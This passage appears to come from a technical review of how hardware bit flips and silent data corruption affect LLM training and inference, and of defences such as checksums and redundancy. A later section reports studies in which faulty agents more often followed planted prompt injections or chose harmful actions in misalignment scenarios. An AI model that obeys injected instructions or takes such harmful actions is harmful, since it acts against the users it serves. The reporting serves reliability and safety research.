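Late detection also makes recovery harder. Training software regularly saves the model in a checkpoint so that it can resume after a failure. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a GPU that produces errors in one out of 10,000 training steps corrupts at least ten checkpoints before anyone notices. Going back to the latest checkpoint then restores a model that already contains the errors.

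### How a wrong value enters the weights

Training consists of many repeated steps, and a fault can enter at each stage of a step:

1. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and calculates its loss. The software discards a wrong activation after the step, but the gradients depend on it.
2. In the backward pass, the software works from the last layer to the first to calculate the gradient, which states for each weight how the loss would change if the weight changed. A wrong number here can corrupt the gradients of every earlier layer.
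3. In the communication stage, the GPUs average the gradients they have calculated from different batches.
4. The optimiser, the part of the software that adjusts the weights, turns the averaged gradient into a change to each weight. It also stores running averages that influence later steps.

Averaging over N GPUs divides an error on one of them by N. This makes a small error negligible, but an error of 10¹⁹ averaged over 1,000 GPUs is still 10¹⁶. Averaging also makes the error harder to find, because all GPUs receive the same wrong average and change their weights in the same wrong way, so comparing their copies of the weights doesn't reveal it. Lei and colleagues saw no errors arise in the communication between GPUs, probably because several layers of checks protect it.

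Most training software then applies gradient clipping. If the length of the gradient exceeds a limit, often 1, the software scales the whole gradient down to that limit. This prevents enormous weight updates but does not remove the error. In a model with 60 million weights and a gradient of length 1, a typical weight has a gradient of about 1/√60,000,000, or 0.00013. If one corrupted value dominates the gradient, clipping reduces it to about 1, which is still about 7,700 times the typical size. Clipping also shrinks the correct gradients to almost nothing, so the model learns very little from that step.

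The common optimiser AdamW limits the damage further. Leaving out small correction terms, it updates each weight w from its gradient g as follows:

m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g

v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²

w ← w − η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m a running average of the gradient and v a running average of its square. Suppose that a weight's gradient is always 1, so that m and v are also 1 and the weight moves by η at each step. A fault now makes the gradient 7,700 for a single step. Then m rises to about 771 and √v to about 243, and the weight moves by 3.2η. An even larger error would hardly change this, because m and √v grow together.

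The effects last much longer than the fault. Because m shrinks by only a tenth per step, the weight keeps moving in the wrong direction and travels about 32η in total. It then barely moves, because v is still far too large, and takes about 10,000 steps to return to half its normal speed.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that if the length of the gradient is infinite, clipping multiplies every gradient by zero. This discards the whole batch on all GPUs, so the weights move only because of the optimizer's stored averages. Without clipping, v, the stored average of squared gradients, can become infinite, and the affected weights then permanently stop changing. In one of their runs without clipping, training stalled completely.

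An error in the weights fades if it raises the loss, because later gradients push the weights back. If the altered weights work equally well on the training text, nothing pushes them back and the difference remains. A run can therefore return to a normal loss but still have different weights than it would have had without the fault.

### Training on defective and simulated hardware

In *Understanding silent data corruption in LLM training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested how hardware faults affect training, using real defective machines that a cloud provider's automatic checks had removed from service. They trained the same model on a healthy machine and a defective one, with software that makes healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the hardware. They compared the machines after each part of a layer, after a single optimiser step and over a longer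 period of training. They synchronised the two machines to keep earlier errors from distorting the comparison. Tyagi and colleagues report that the study covered 30 machines and up to 4,500 steps.

According to Altenbernd and colleagues' summary of the results, the defects silently altered gradients and weights and led the models to different solutions. Some runs that adapted an existing model to a new task had loss spikes of varying severity. Checks on matrix multiplication missed most of the errors, which suggests that they arose elsewhere, as many did at ByteDance. Amazon's *Connecting the impact of silent data corruption with different training characteristics*, which also used defective hardware, found that the damage depended strongly on how stable the training was to begin with.

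Researchers can't adjust real defects, so in *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuit design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU and collected more than 6,000 patterns of wrong values. They inserted these into the training of two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and GPT-2 Medium (355 million weights). They completed 7,664 runs, each using 16 GPUs, one of them faulty, and varied how often the fault became active.

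They measured the results by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. Without faults, the perplexity was 28.5, which means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28.5 equally likely words. The table shows the outcomes for GPT-2 Small in three number formats. FP16 and BF16 (bfloat16) use 16 bits per number, and FP8 uses eight.

| Format | Perplexity within 1% of normal | Perplexity changed by more than 1% | Crashed |
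|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| BF16 | 67% | 6% | 27% |
| FP8 | 58% | 0.5% | 42% |

Tyagi and colleagues call FP8 the most resilient format because the FP8 runs that survived had almost normal perplexity. However, FP8 runs also crashed most often. An operator worried about undetected damage would prefer a crash, but crashes still interrupt training. The researchers attribute the crashes to the narrower range of lower-precision formats. That can't be right for BF16, which has a much wider range than FP16.

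Tyagi and colleagues chose the fault rates themselves, so these percentages are not forecasts for a data centre. Faults that were active in up to 1 per cent of steps did not measurably change the final perplexity, while rates of 5 per cent and above did. With a fault active in every step, the typical FP16 run still ended at a normal perplexity of 28.6, but one run in twenty ended at 192 or worse. Faults that began early in training did more harm than later ones.

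The results give some support to the idea that training absorbs errors. They also suggest that the most harmful defects are the easiest to find, because a replay soon exposes a GPU that is wrong in every step, while one that is wrong once in 10,000 steps can go undetected for a long time but does less damage per step. In some runs, however, the weights drifted steadily away from those of the fault-free run even though the loss stayed close to normal. Models from these runs, and from runs whose loss had spiked and recovered, scored measurably lower on two tests of language understanding.

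### Where in the computation errors do lasting harm

Altenbernd and colleagues flipped individual bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while a GPU trained models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. As in image classifiers, only flips in exponent bits measurably affected the loss. The effect depended on how often the faults occurred. The table gives the loss of the smallest model after 1,000 steps with faults in a sensitive part of the backward pass.

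| Steps with a fault | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| All | 7.38 |

In longer runs, faults lasted one to five steps and occurred about once every 100 steps. Each fault set training back by 30 to 40 steps. Repeating a step whenever the optimiser made an unusually large change brought the loss back to normal at all three model sizes.

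In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how faults in different parts of a transformer layer affect training. They corrupted 100,000 values at a time in 1 per cent of the steps and recorded the largest rise in the loss and the rise that remained at the end. In the forward pass, the faults that caused the largest spikes in the loss were not the ones that left it highest at the end.

The difference comes from attention, which lets a language model combine information from different words. For each word, the model calculates a query, a key and a value. It scores a word's query against the keys of other words, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and uses the shares to average the values. A corrupted value can be enormous and cause an obvious spike, but the effect mostly fades as training continues. A corrupted query or key makes the model attend to the wrong words.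 The result is still an average of normal values, so nothing looks unusual, but the model learns from the wrong combination. Query and key faults caused only small spikes but the largest rise in the final loss.

The three studies disagree about which pass is more sensitive.

| Study | Set-up | Most harmful faults | Less harmful faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | One GPU, single flipped bits | Backward pass | Forward pass |
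| Tyagi and colleagues | 16 GPUs, patterns from simulated defects | Forward pass, and gradients passed between layers | Gradients of the weights |
| Xia and colleagues | Many values, four flipped bits in each | Queries and keys, and most gradients | Values and most other forward results |

This is partly because averaging across 16 GPUs reduces an error in the gradient of a weight to a sixteenth of its size before it reaches the optimiser, whereas training on one GPU doesn't reduce it. Errors in the forward pass affect all later calculations on the faulty GPU before any averaging. The errors also differed in size, so none of these rankings is likely to hold for every system.

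### The TrainSDC defence

Xia and colleagues used their findings to build a defence. It calculates all queries and keys twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For the other forward calculations, it compares how much selected layers enlarge their data on each GPU. If either check fails, it repeats the step.

For the backward pass, the defence makes gradients less vulnerable to flipped bits. Flipping an exponent bit enlarges a number only if the bit was 0, and most gradients are so small that many of their exponent bits are 0. The software therefore multiplies the loss, and hence every gradient, by 2¹⁵, then divides the gradients by 2¹⁵ before the update. For example, a gradient of 2⁻²⁰ has the exponent code 01101011, and flipping the fourth bit from the left would make it 65,536 times larger. After scaling, the code is 01111010, and the same flip makes the gradient 65,536 times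 smaller. The top bit is still 0 after scaling, so flipping it remains dangerous.

Xia and colleagues tested the defence on two models with 813 faults in about as many steps, far more than any operator has reported.

| Model | Wrong values per fault | Rise in perplexity without defence | Rise with defence | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 10 | 4.04 | none | 1.65% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 100,000 | training failed | 0.17 | 1.65% |
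| Qwen3-0.6B | 10 | 5.43 | none | 6.76% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100,000 | training failed | 0.18 | 6.76% |

The detector for the other forward calculations is weaker than these results suggest. In a separate test with ten wrong values per fault, it detected 35 per cent of the faults in Llama and 15 per cent in Qwen. Scaling the gradients provided most of the protection against small faults. On its own, it cut the rise in Llama's perplexity from 4.04 to 0.07.

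A more serious limitation is that TrainSDC assumes transient faults. Repeating a calculation on the same GPU reveals an error only if the results differ, and a permanent defect can give the same wrong answer both times. Xia and colleagues also switched the faults off while repeating a step, as Altenbernd and colleagues did. The defects at ByteDance were permanent but usually caused errors only intermittently, so repeating a calculation would often expose them, but not on a GPU that fails every time.

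### Changes in behaviour that the loss does not show

Nobody has yet shown whether hardware faults during training can change a model in ways that matter for safety while leaving its final loss normal. LLM-PRISM, TrainSDC and the study by Altenbernd and colleagues measured loss, distance between weights and, in some cases, language skills, but did not test whether a model refuses dangerous requests or behaves honestly. Their models were also far smaller than commercial ones and had not gone through the later training that teaches such behaviour.

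The average loss is too coarse to rule out such changes. Suppose one word in 10,000 of the test text depends on a safety-relevant behaviour, and a fault reduces the probability the model gives to the right word in those places to 37 per cent of its former value. The loss on those words rises by 1, but the average rises by only 0.0001. In Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, healthy runs with different random starting points varied by about 0.006, sixty times as much.

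Some evidence suggests that small changes in loss can accompany larger changes in output. In Xia and colleagues' test with ten wrong values per fault and no defence, the Llama model's loss rose by only 0.017, yet its top prediction for the next word differed from the fault-free model's about 6 per cent of the time. With the defence, it differed about 1 per cent of the time. The models were at an early stage of training, and a different word is not necessarily a worse one.

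There are also reasons to expect little harm. Hardware faults are not aimed at any particular behaviour, and two runs without faults also end with different weights if their random starting points differ. Developers test the finished model, so they may catch a harmful change whatever its cause, provided the tests cover the affected behaviour. An experiment could settle much of this by training many models with realistic faults and many without, giving them all the same safety training, and checking whether more of the models trained with faults behave badly.

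## Faults while language models and agents are running

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. It runs once for each token and builds on the previous tokens, so a fault can affect everything that follows. An image classifier runs only once per image, and its next answer does not depend on its last.

### How an error carries over

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, divide the process into three stages:

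1. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole prompt. It stores the keys and values that attention needs in a part of memory called the KV cache.
2. In the first-token stage, it calculates the first token of the answer.
3. In the decode stage, it takes the latest token, combines it with the stored keys and values, and calculates the next token. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

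A wrong activation disappears after one step unless it changes the chosen token or enters the KV cache. A wrong key or value stays in the cache, where it can influence every later token of the answer. A wrong weight affects all tokens, including those in later answers, until the software reloads the weights.

A wrong token can also affect the tokens after it, because the model generates each new token from the text so far. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which a fault turned a plus into a minus in the second step of a maths solution. The model continued from the wrong sign and reached a wrong result.

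Free text is also harder to score than a category, because many answers can be equally good. Even healthy hardware can produce different texts, since changing the number or version of the GPUs can alter how numbers are rounded, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. In reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps, a tiny difference in an early token can lead to a different line of argument. Some studies of faults therefore count wrong final answers, others measure overlap with a reference text, and others count any changed token as an error, so their failure rates are not directly comparable.

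### One bit and a few critical moments

Huang and colleagues tested three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights on 13 sets of questions. In each run, they flipped one random bit in either an activation or a weight, both stored as 16-bit floating-point numbers (FP16). They repeated this ten times for every question and setting. Averaged over the three models, accuracy fell by at most about 4 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5 points on programming tasks.

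Nearly all of this harm may come from the top exponent bit, as in image classifiers. On a set of yes/no questions called BoolQ, the Phi model scored 84.0 per cent without faults and 62.8 per cent when the flip hit the top exponent bit of an activation during prefill. A random flip hits that bit one time in 16, so these cases alone would lower the average by

(84.0 − 62.8) / 16 ≈ 1.3 points

The measured loss for random flips in that stage was also 1.3 points. Two flips in the same weight are twice as likely as one to include the top exponent bit, and they did about twice as much damage. Phi's average over all 13 tests was 65.5 per cent without faults, 64.0 with one flipped bit in a weight and 61.9 with two.

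The timing of a fault also matters. In the multiple-choice tests, the first token was the answer, so faults in the decode stage had almost no effect. Flips in activations did the most harm in the first-token stage, while flips in weights did more harm during prefill. In programming tasks, flips in weights did more harm than flips in activations because they affected the whole answer.

In longer answers, early errors were harder to recover from than late ones. Huang and colleagues also injected 100 faults at every fourth step of the answer to one maths problem. The final result was almost always correct after faults at most steps, but faults at two steps reduced accuracy by up to 10 per cent. They suggest that these steps produce important tokens, such as a number in a calculation.

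Flipping a bit in the KV cache lowered accuracy on science questions by only 0.2 to 0.8 points, even though the cache holds its contents for a long time. This may be because attention averages over many stored tokens. The effect depended heavily on the layer, however. Phi scored 82.5 per cent with faults in layer 8's cache and 73.3 per cent with faults in layer 9's.

### Crashes on a real GPU

In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted the instructions that an NVIDIA A100 GPU executes, including those that calculate memory addresses. This let them measure how often a fault crashes the program, which flipping bits in weights and activations cannot show. They tested six small models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights. Most experiments used 3,000 to 5,000 runs per model.

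With one flipped bit, an average of 21.7 per cent of runs crashed or gave a different output. With eight, 85.6 per cent did. If each flip independently had a 21.7 per cent chance of causing a failure, eight flips would do so in

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 86%

of runs. The faults therefore seem to have acted independently, without making one another worse.

Crashes were far more common than silent errors at every bit position tested except the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number. Flipping that bit caused silent errors in up to 24 per cent of runs, compared with about 1 per cent or less for lower bits. More than 90 per cent of crashes had identifiable causes, mostly invalid memory addresses or registers.

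Chai and colleagues traced 200 silent errors to their causes. Wrong numbers caused 89 per cent of them, including one in which 0.2 became about 7 × 10³⁷. The other 11 per cent came from wrong addresses, which made the GPU read or write the wrong place in memory.

### Why studies disagree about the weakest part

A transformer's embedding table turns tokens into lists of numbers. These pass through a series of blocks, each with attention and feed-forward layers, and an output layer then scores every possible next token. In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in these parts at various rates. Their ranking of the parts differs from those in the other two studies.

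| Study | Faults | Most sensitive | Least sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One flipped bit in an activation | Last three or four blocks, especially a feed-forward layer that shortens the list of numbers | A feed-forward layer that lengthens the list |
| Chai and colleagues | One flipped bit in a GPU instruction | Output layer | Normalisation layers |
| Wen and colleagues | Flipped weight bits at a fixed rate | Attention and feed-forward layers | Embedding table |

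Much of the disagreement comes from what the studies measured. Chai and colleagues calculated how often an error changed the model's output once it had altered the results of one part of the model. This measure does not depend on the part's size. Wen and colleagues applied the same error rate everywhere, so larger parts received more bit flips. The feed-forward layers are the largest, with over 60 per cent of the weights.

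The output layer and the last blocks may be sensitive because few or no later layers can dampen an error there, but sensitivity does not depend on position alone. In the larger Llama model, Chai and colleagues found the highest error rate, nearly 30 per cent, in the first layer.

### Fluent mistakes

Sun and colleagues distinguish distorted outputs, such as endless repetition, from subtly wrong ones, which read normally but contain a mistake. They injected more than 13 million faults into models running on multiple-choice, maths, translation and other tasks. On maths problems, 13.3 per cent of outputs were distorted after two bit flips in a weight, compared with about 1 per cent after bit flips in an activation. In most of the maths tests, more than half of the wrong answers were subtly wrong, so a user could easily miss them.

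Wen and colleagues observed that reasoning models failed in different ways as the error rate rose. At low error rates, the text stayed fluent but the logic was wrong. At higher rates, the models mixed languages or stopped too early, and eventually produced meaningless tokens. Models that write code went abruptly from faulty logic to meaningless tokens once more than about one bit in a billion had flipped.

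Some of the logical errors at the lowest fault rates were probably not caused by hardware faults. The lowest rate was one flipped bit per trillion. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so about nine out of ten copies would contain no flipped bit. The models also had to solve difficult competition problems, which they can get wrong even when the hardware works correctly.

Other kinds of damage can also leave a model fluent. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) damaged models by adding noise, removing parts or compressing them. The models still gave fluent answers in the requested form, and their confidence fell more slowly than their accuracy. Wang and Bagci could not reliably tell how much a model had lost without questions that had known answers. They did not test bit flips, but the result suggests that ordinary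 use may not reveal that a model is damaged.

### Are longer answers more fragile?

Sun and colleagues found that faults lowered performance by 3.2 per cent on tasks with written answers and by 1.65 per cent on multiple-choice tasks. They attribute the difference to errors that spread from token to token. Wang and Bagci object that such comparisons ignore guessing. On a yes/no question, a model that knows nothing still scores 50 per cent, so a loss of 4 points is a larger part of its real ability than it seems. They correct for this with

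c = (a − κ) / (a₀ − κ)

where a is the accuracy with faults, a₀ the accuracy without them, and κ the accuracy of guessing. The result c is the share of ability that remains. The table applies the formula to Huang and colleagues' averages for the most harmful type of fault in each test.

| Test | Answer | Without faults | With faults | Loss in points | Share of ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
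| BoolQ | Yes or no | 83.7% | 79.5% | 4.2 | 13% |
| WinoGrande | One of two options | 62.8% | 60.4% | 2.5 | 19% |
| HumanEval | Program code | 42.4% | 37.4% | 5.0 | 12% |
| GSM8K | Maths solution | 61.2% | 59.0% | 2.2 | 4% |

After the correction, written maths solutions are the least affected of the four, and code is no more fragile than yes/no answers. The higher loss for written answers therefore depends partly on the scoring.

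Sun and colleagues found that writing out intermediate steps made models more reliable on reasoning tasks, because a model can use a later step to recover from a wrong token. Wang and Bagci point out that this comparison used the same questions with and without the steps, which makes it more informative than comparing different tasks. The finding does not show that ever longer reasoning is safer, since each additional token is another opportunity for a fault.

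### Model size and number format

There is no consistent evidence that larger models tolerate faults better. Sun and colleagues compared five versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 32 billion weights and saw no clear trend. Chai and colleagues found that the larger model in each family crashed or gave a different output less often overall, but it was more reliable in only 7 of 18 task-by-task comparisons.

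Some larger models in Wen and colleagues' tests deteriorated at lower error rates than smaller ones. A larger model receives more bit flips at the same error rate, so this result does not show that each flip did more harm. In practice, larger models are still exposed to more faults because they use more memory and computation.

The number format has a clearer effect. Huang and colleagues rank integers as the most resilient, followed by float16, 32-bit floating point and bfloat16. Sun and colleagues also found integers resilient. They compared a bfloat16 model with quantised versions, whose weights had been converted to 4-bit and 8-bit integers. The quantised versions kept nearly all of their performance after two bit flips in a weight.

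Models with integer weights can still fail badly. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials with random flips in an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a small language model. The flips had little effect in most trials, but in 26 of them (5.2 per cent) perplexity rose above 100, and it reached 6,442 in the worst. The error rate was extreme, at 3 flips per 10,000 bits, or about 200,000 flips per trial. However, the study also identified single flips that could cause a catastrophic failure.

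Results conflict for mixture-of-experts models, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, or experts. Huang and colleagues found that flipping one bit in a weight did about half as much harm to a mixture-of-experts model as to an ordinary one on the ARC science questions, probably because most experts were inactive. Sun and colleagues found the mixture-of-experts model slightly more fragile on ARC and other multiple-choice questions, but more resilient in translation and question answering. Sun's team used different models and flipped two bits instead of one.

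Sun and colleagues also flipped bits in the router, which then chose different experts in 78.6 per cent of these tests. Huang and colleagues note that the router holds less than 0.1 per cent of the weights, so random faults rarely hit it.

### Agents that act on a faulty model's output

An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task over several steps, such as reading messages and then making a payment. A wrong output may lead to a wrong action, but the agent may also detect the failure and try again. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, tested which happens.

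For each faulty run, they picked one weight at random, flipped two of its bits and left it that way until the task ended. The tools and the rest of the software worked correctly. They ran 218 tasks a total of 6,814 times, with 8 to 13 normal runs and 15 to 25 faulty runs per task. The tasks came from three benchmarks:

- HomeBench asks a model to turn a request into commands for a smart home, in a single answer.
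- AgentDojo gives an agent tasks that require several steps and tools. Some of the data contain a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has planted to divert the agent.
- Agentic Misalignment places a model in scenarios where it can choose a harmful action.

The main model was Qwen3.6-27B. For comparison, they also ran Qwen3.8-27B and Granite4.1-30B on AgentDojo and Agentic Misalignment.

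Rubey and colleagues flipped two bits because error-correcting code (ECC) in modern GPUs corrects single flips, and Sun and colleagues give the same reason. But ECC usually detects double flips, so their tests better represent memory without ECC, or cases in which ECC fails, than a normally protected data-centre GPU.

On HomeBench, where the model answers only once, the share of correct answers fell from 75.6 to 71.4 per cent. On AgentDojo, agents could correct their mistakes. Rubey and colleagues looked at malformed tool calls, which the software cannot execute, and "token storms", in which the model repeats one token until it reaches its length limit. An agent counts as having recovered if it still completed the task.

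| Model | Token storms | Recovery | Malformed tool calls | Recovery | Tasks completed, normal → faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 11.3% | 0% | 11.0% | 24.4% | 56.0% → 52.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.3% | 0% | 61.4% | 25.9% | 51.0% → 57.0% |
| Granite4.1-30B | 4.8% | 0% | 2.3% | 3.3% | 32.0% → 28.4% |

Some agents recovered from malformed tool calls by noticing that the intended change had not happened and sending a corrected call. Others found the mistake by comparing the call with the tool's required format. A token storm contained no valid action, so the benchmark ended the task.

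Faults probably did not cause most of Qwen3.8-27B's malformed calls. Flipping two bits in one weight is usually harmless, yet the rate of malformed calls was 61.4 per cent, and the model completed more tasks with faults than without. Rubey and colleagues' table gives no rate for runs without faults. The model's recovery rate may therefore mostly measure how it handles its ordinary mistakes.

Faults also increased the average number of output tokens by 51.3 per cent on HomeBench, 31.7 per cent on Agentic Misalignment and 5.6 per cent on AgentDojo. In Rubey and colleagues' data, token storms accounted for 96 per cent of the additional tokens, and no agent recovered from one. This suggests that recovery was not the main cause of the increase, although Rubey and colleagues attribute the increase to recovery.

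Some faulty agents behaved normally except for one wrong decision. They misread a number, changed a transaction without justification or reported a problem to the wrong recipient. Their commands were valid, so a format check would not catch these errors. Rubey and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

These results do not show whether errors build up over many steps. Task completion on AgentDojo fell slightly for two models and rose for the third. An agent that checks its own work does so with the same damaged weights, so recovery may be harder than after a brief fault that affects only one step.

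### Refusals and other safety behaviour

None of these studies tested whether a faulty model still refuses dangerous requests, though Rubey and colleagues did measure whether it resists prompt injections and whether it chooses harmful actions.

On average, random faults barely changed how often prompt injections succeeded. The success rate went from 32.7 to 32.5 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B, from 2.6 to 3.0 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 51.3 to 49.7 for Granite4.1-30B. Rubey and colleagues counted only cases in which the agent completed the user's task both with and without the fault, so that broken runs would not distort the comparison.

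A single fault could still make a large difference. Rubey and colleagues chose one that had led to a successful prompt injection and tested Qwen3.6-27B with that fault on all AgentDojo tasks. Injections succeeded in 43 per cent of cases, up from 31 per cent without the fault. In tasks involving the messaging service Slack, the rate rose from 57 to 92 per cent. The model completed 58 per cent of the users' tasks with the fault and 56 per cent without it, so a test of its usefulness would not have revealed the problem. Because they selected this fault for its harmful effect, the result does not show how common such faults are.

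In the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, the share of runs with a harmful action rose from 33.3 per cent without faults to 42.2 per cent with faults for Qwen3.6-27B. It fell from 5.6 to 3.4 per cent for Qwen3.8-27B and from 5.6 to 4.5 per cent for Granite4.1-30B. These percentages are consistent with about 54 normal and 90 faulty runs per model, so few that even the nine-point increase could easily be due to chance. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from normal variation.

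Evidence on truthfulness is also mixed. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. Sun and colleagues found that scores on it barely changed on average and improved after faults in activations. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the average accuracy of the three models fell by up to 2.4 points.

All of these results concern random faults. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip may do much more damage.

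## Ways to protect a network, and their dependence on the chip

Error-correcting code (ECC) protects numbers in memory, but beam tests showed that it does not stop many of the most harmful errors, which start in schedulers and arithmetic units. Designers can also repeat calculations, check results, limit how large a value can become, or train the network to cope with errors. Some of these methods add almost no overhead, while others triple the amount of computation. How well each method works depends on the errors a particular chip produces.

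### Repeating the whole calculation

The simplest protection is to run the network twice and compare the outputs. A difference reveals an error but not which output is wrong, so the system has to run the network again or stop. With three runs it can take the majority answer, a method called triple modular redundancy (TMR). Duplication adds about 100 per cent to the computation. *FAT* (Zahid, Gambardella and colleagues, 2020) puts the overhead of triplicating an accelerator at over 200 per cent, because the chip needs a circuit to count the votes as well as the two extra copies.

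Repetition works well against a particle strike that corrupts only one run, but not against an error that affects every run. If all runs read the same stored weights, one flipped bit in a weight changes every output in the same way. A permanent defect in an arithmetic unit can do the same if every run uses that unit. This is also the main weakness of the repeated calculations in TrainSDC. Separate chips with separate memories avoid both problems, but the system then needs two or three copies of the hardware.

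A lockstep processor runs the same instructions on two identical cores, and a circuit compares their results at every step. Designers often run one core a few clock cycles behind the other, so that a brief dip in the supply voltage affects the two cores at different points in the program. Lockstep can reveal an error long before it reaches the network's output. However, it needs twice the circuitry, can't identify which core is right, and misses design bugs that both cores share. Doubling a small control processor is affordable, but doubling the thousands of arithmetic units in a GPU is far more expensive.

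Liu and colleagues describe a form of voting that uses fewer resources by replacing three copies of a large network with several small networks. Together, the small networks can be about as accurate as the large one, and a voting circuit that compares their scores prevents most of the wrong answers that soft errors would cause.

### Protecting only the sensitive parts

Since most faults do no harm, a designer can save money through selective hardening, which means protecting only the parts where faults do the most damage. One approach that Liu and colleagues review triplicates only the most vulnerable layers. Another uses an accelerator with a highly reliable section and an ordinary one, and assigns the most important neurons to the reliable section.

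Zahid and colleagues measured this saving in networks whose weights and activations have only a few bits each. They forced one channel at a time to a fixed value, as a defective processing unit might. To guarantee that no single stuck channel would push one network's share of misclassified images above 13.84 per cent, they had to triplicate 278 channels. After training the network to tolerate such faults, they had to triplicate only two.

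The guarantee covers only the kind of fault tested. Studies disagree about which layers are most sensitive, partly because they test different faults, and retraining a network can change its weak points. If the parts to protect are chosen for one network and one kind of fault, vulnerable parts may therefore be left unprotected after an update or on a different chip.

### Checksums on matrix products

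Most of a network's arithmetic consists of matrix multiplication, which has a built-in check. The sum of each column in the product can also be calculated directly from the two input matrices. Take

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

where each inner bracket is a row. The columns of A add up to 4 and 6. Multiplying these sums by B gives

4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

The full product is

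A × B = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

and its columns do add up to 62 and 72. Now suppose that a fault changes the 22 to 30. The second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, which reveals the error.

Row sums can locate the error. The rows of B add up to 11 and 15, so the first row of the product should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41, but with the error it adds up to 49. The wrong number is therefore in the first row and second column and is 8 too large, so the chip can restore the 22 without repeating the multiplication. Engineers call this method algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT).

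Several errors can cancel out. If the 22 becomes 30 and the 50 below it becomes 42, the column still adds up to 72, although the row sums are wrong. If the fault also changes the 19 to 11 and the 43 to 51, every row and column sum is correct even though all four numbers are wrong. Random errors rarely cancel this way, but a defective circuit might produce regular patterns of errors that cancel more often.

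A checksum also can't detect an error in the matrices that occurs before the chip calculates the checksum. If a weight in A changes before the chip adds up the columns, the chip uses the wrong weight for both the checksum and the product, so they still match. Calculating the sums of the weights in advance and storing them separately solves this problem for weights but not for activations, which are recalculated for each new input to the network.

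Checksums add little arithmetic. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications and additions, while checking the column sums takes about three million operations, or 0.3 per cent as many. The increase in running time can be much larger. *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training* (Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2025) lists extra running times of 23 and 57 per cent for two earlier checksum methods. One likely reason is that the chip has to read large matrices from memory again to add them up.

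Some designers use checksums to run chips faster. Liu and colleagues describe an accelerator that runs above its normal clock speed and uses checksums to catch the resulting timing errors. This design raised its throughput by up to 60 per cent.

### Why rounding leaves a gap

With integers, the two ways of calculating a column sum give the same result as long as no sum exceeds the range of the format. With floating-point numbers, the results can differ, because the chip rounds after each operation and the order of operations therefore matters. In the 16-bit format FP16, for example, the numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 go up in steps of 2. Adding 1 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again, and so does adding another 1. But adding the two ones first and then adding 2,048 gives 2,050.

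A floating-point checksum can therefore be slightly off even when the chip works perfectly. The software has to accept differences up to some tolerance, or it would constantly raise false alarms. With a tolerance of 10, changing the 22 to 30 in the example would go unnoticed, because the sum is off by only 8. In large matrices, each sum contains thousands of rounded numbers, so the tolerance usually has to be larger. An entry that should be 0.5 could then become 8, 16 times its correct value, without being detected.

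An error of this size often makes no difference to a single answer. It matters more if a permanent defect repeats it in every multiplication or if it enters the weights during training.

A tolerance can also prevent unnecessary recalculation. ReaLM (2025), a design for language model accelerators, uses statistical checksums and repeats a calculation only when the size and frequency of the deviations justify it. This works because a language model can absorb some errors but not others. Which errors it can absorb depends on the model, so a different model may need different thresholds.

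Even an exact checksum covers only the multiplication, whereas many of the defective GPUs found in data centres first made errors in other operations.

### Limits on activation values

The most damaging bit flips in image classifiers turn an ordinary number into an enormous one. A simple defence is to record the normal maximum activation in each layer and treat anything larger as an error. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) tested several versions of this defence. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its purpose.

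To find the limits, they ran 143,000 training images through each classifier and recorded the smallest and largest activations. In ResNet-50, the largest values ranged from about 1 to 45, depending on the layer. They then compared different ways of replacing a value x that exceeds the upper limit T:

- Ranger, an earlier method, replaces x with T.
- Clipping, which comes from a method called FT-ClipAct, replaces x with 0.
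- Backflip, one of their own methods, tries to infer which bit flipped. It replaces x with 0 if x is more than 2⁶⁴ times the limit, with 2 if x is between 2T and that value, and with T if x is only slightly too large.

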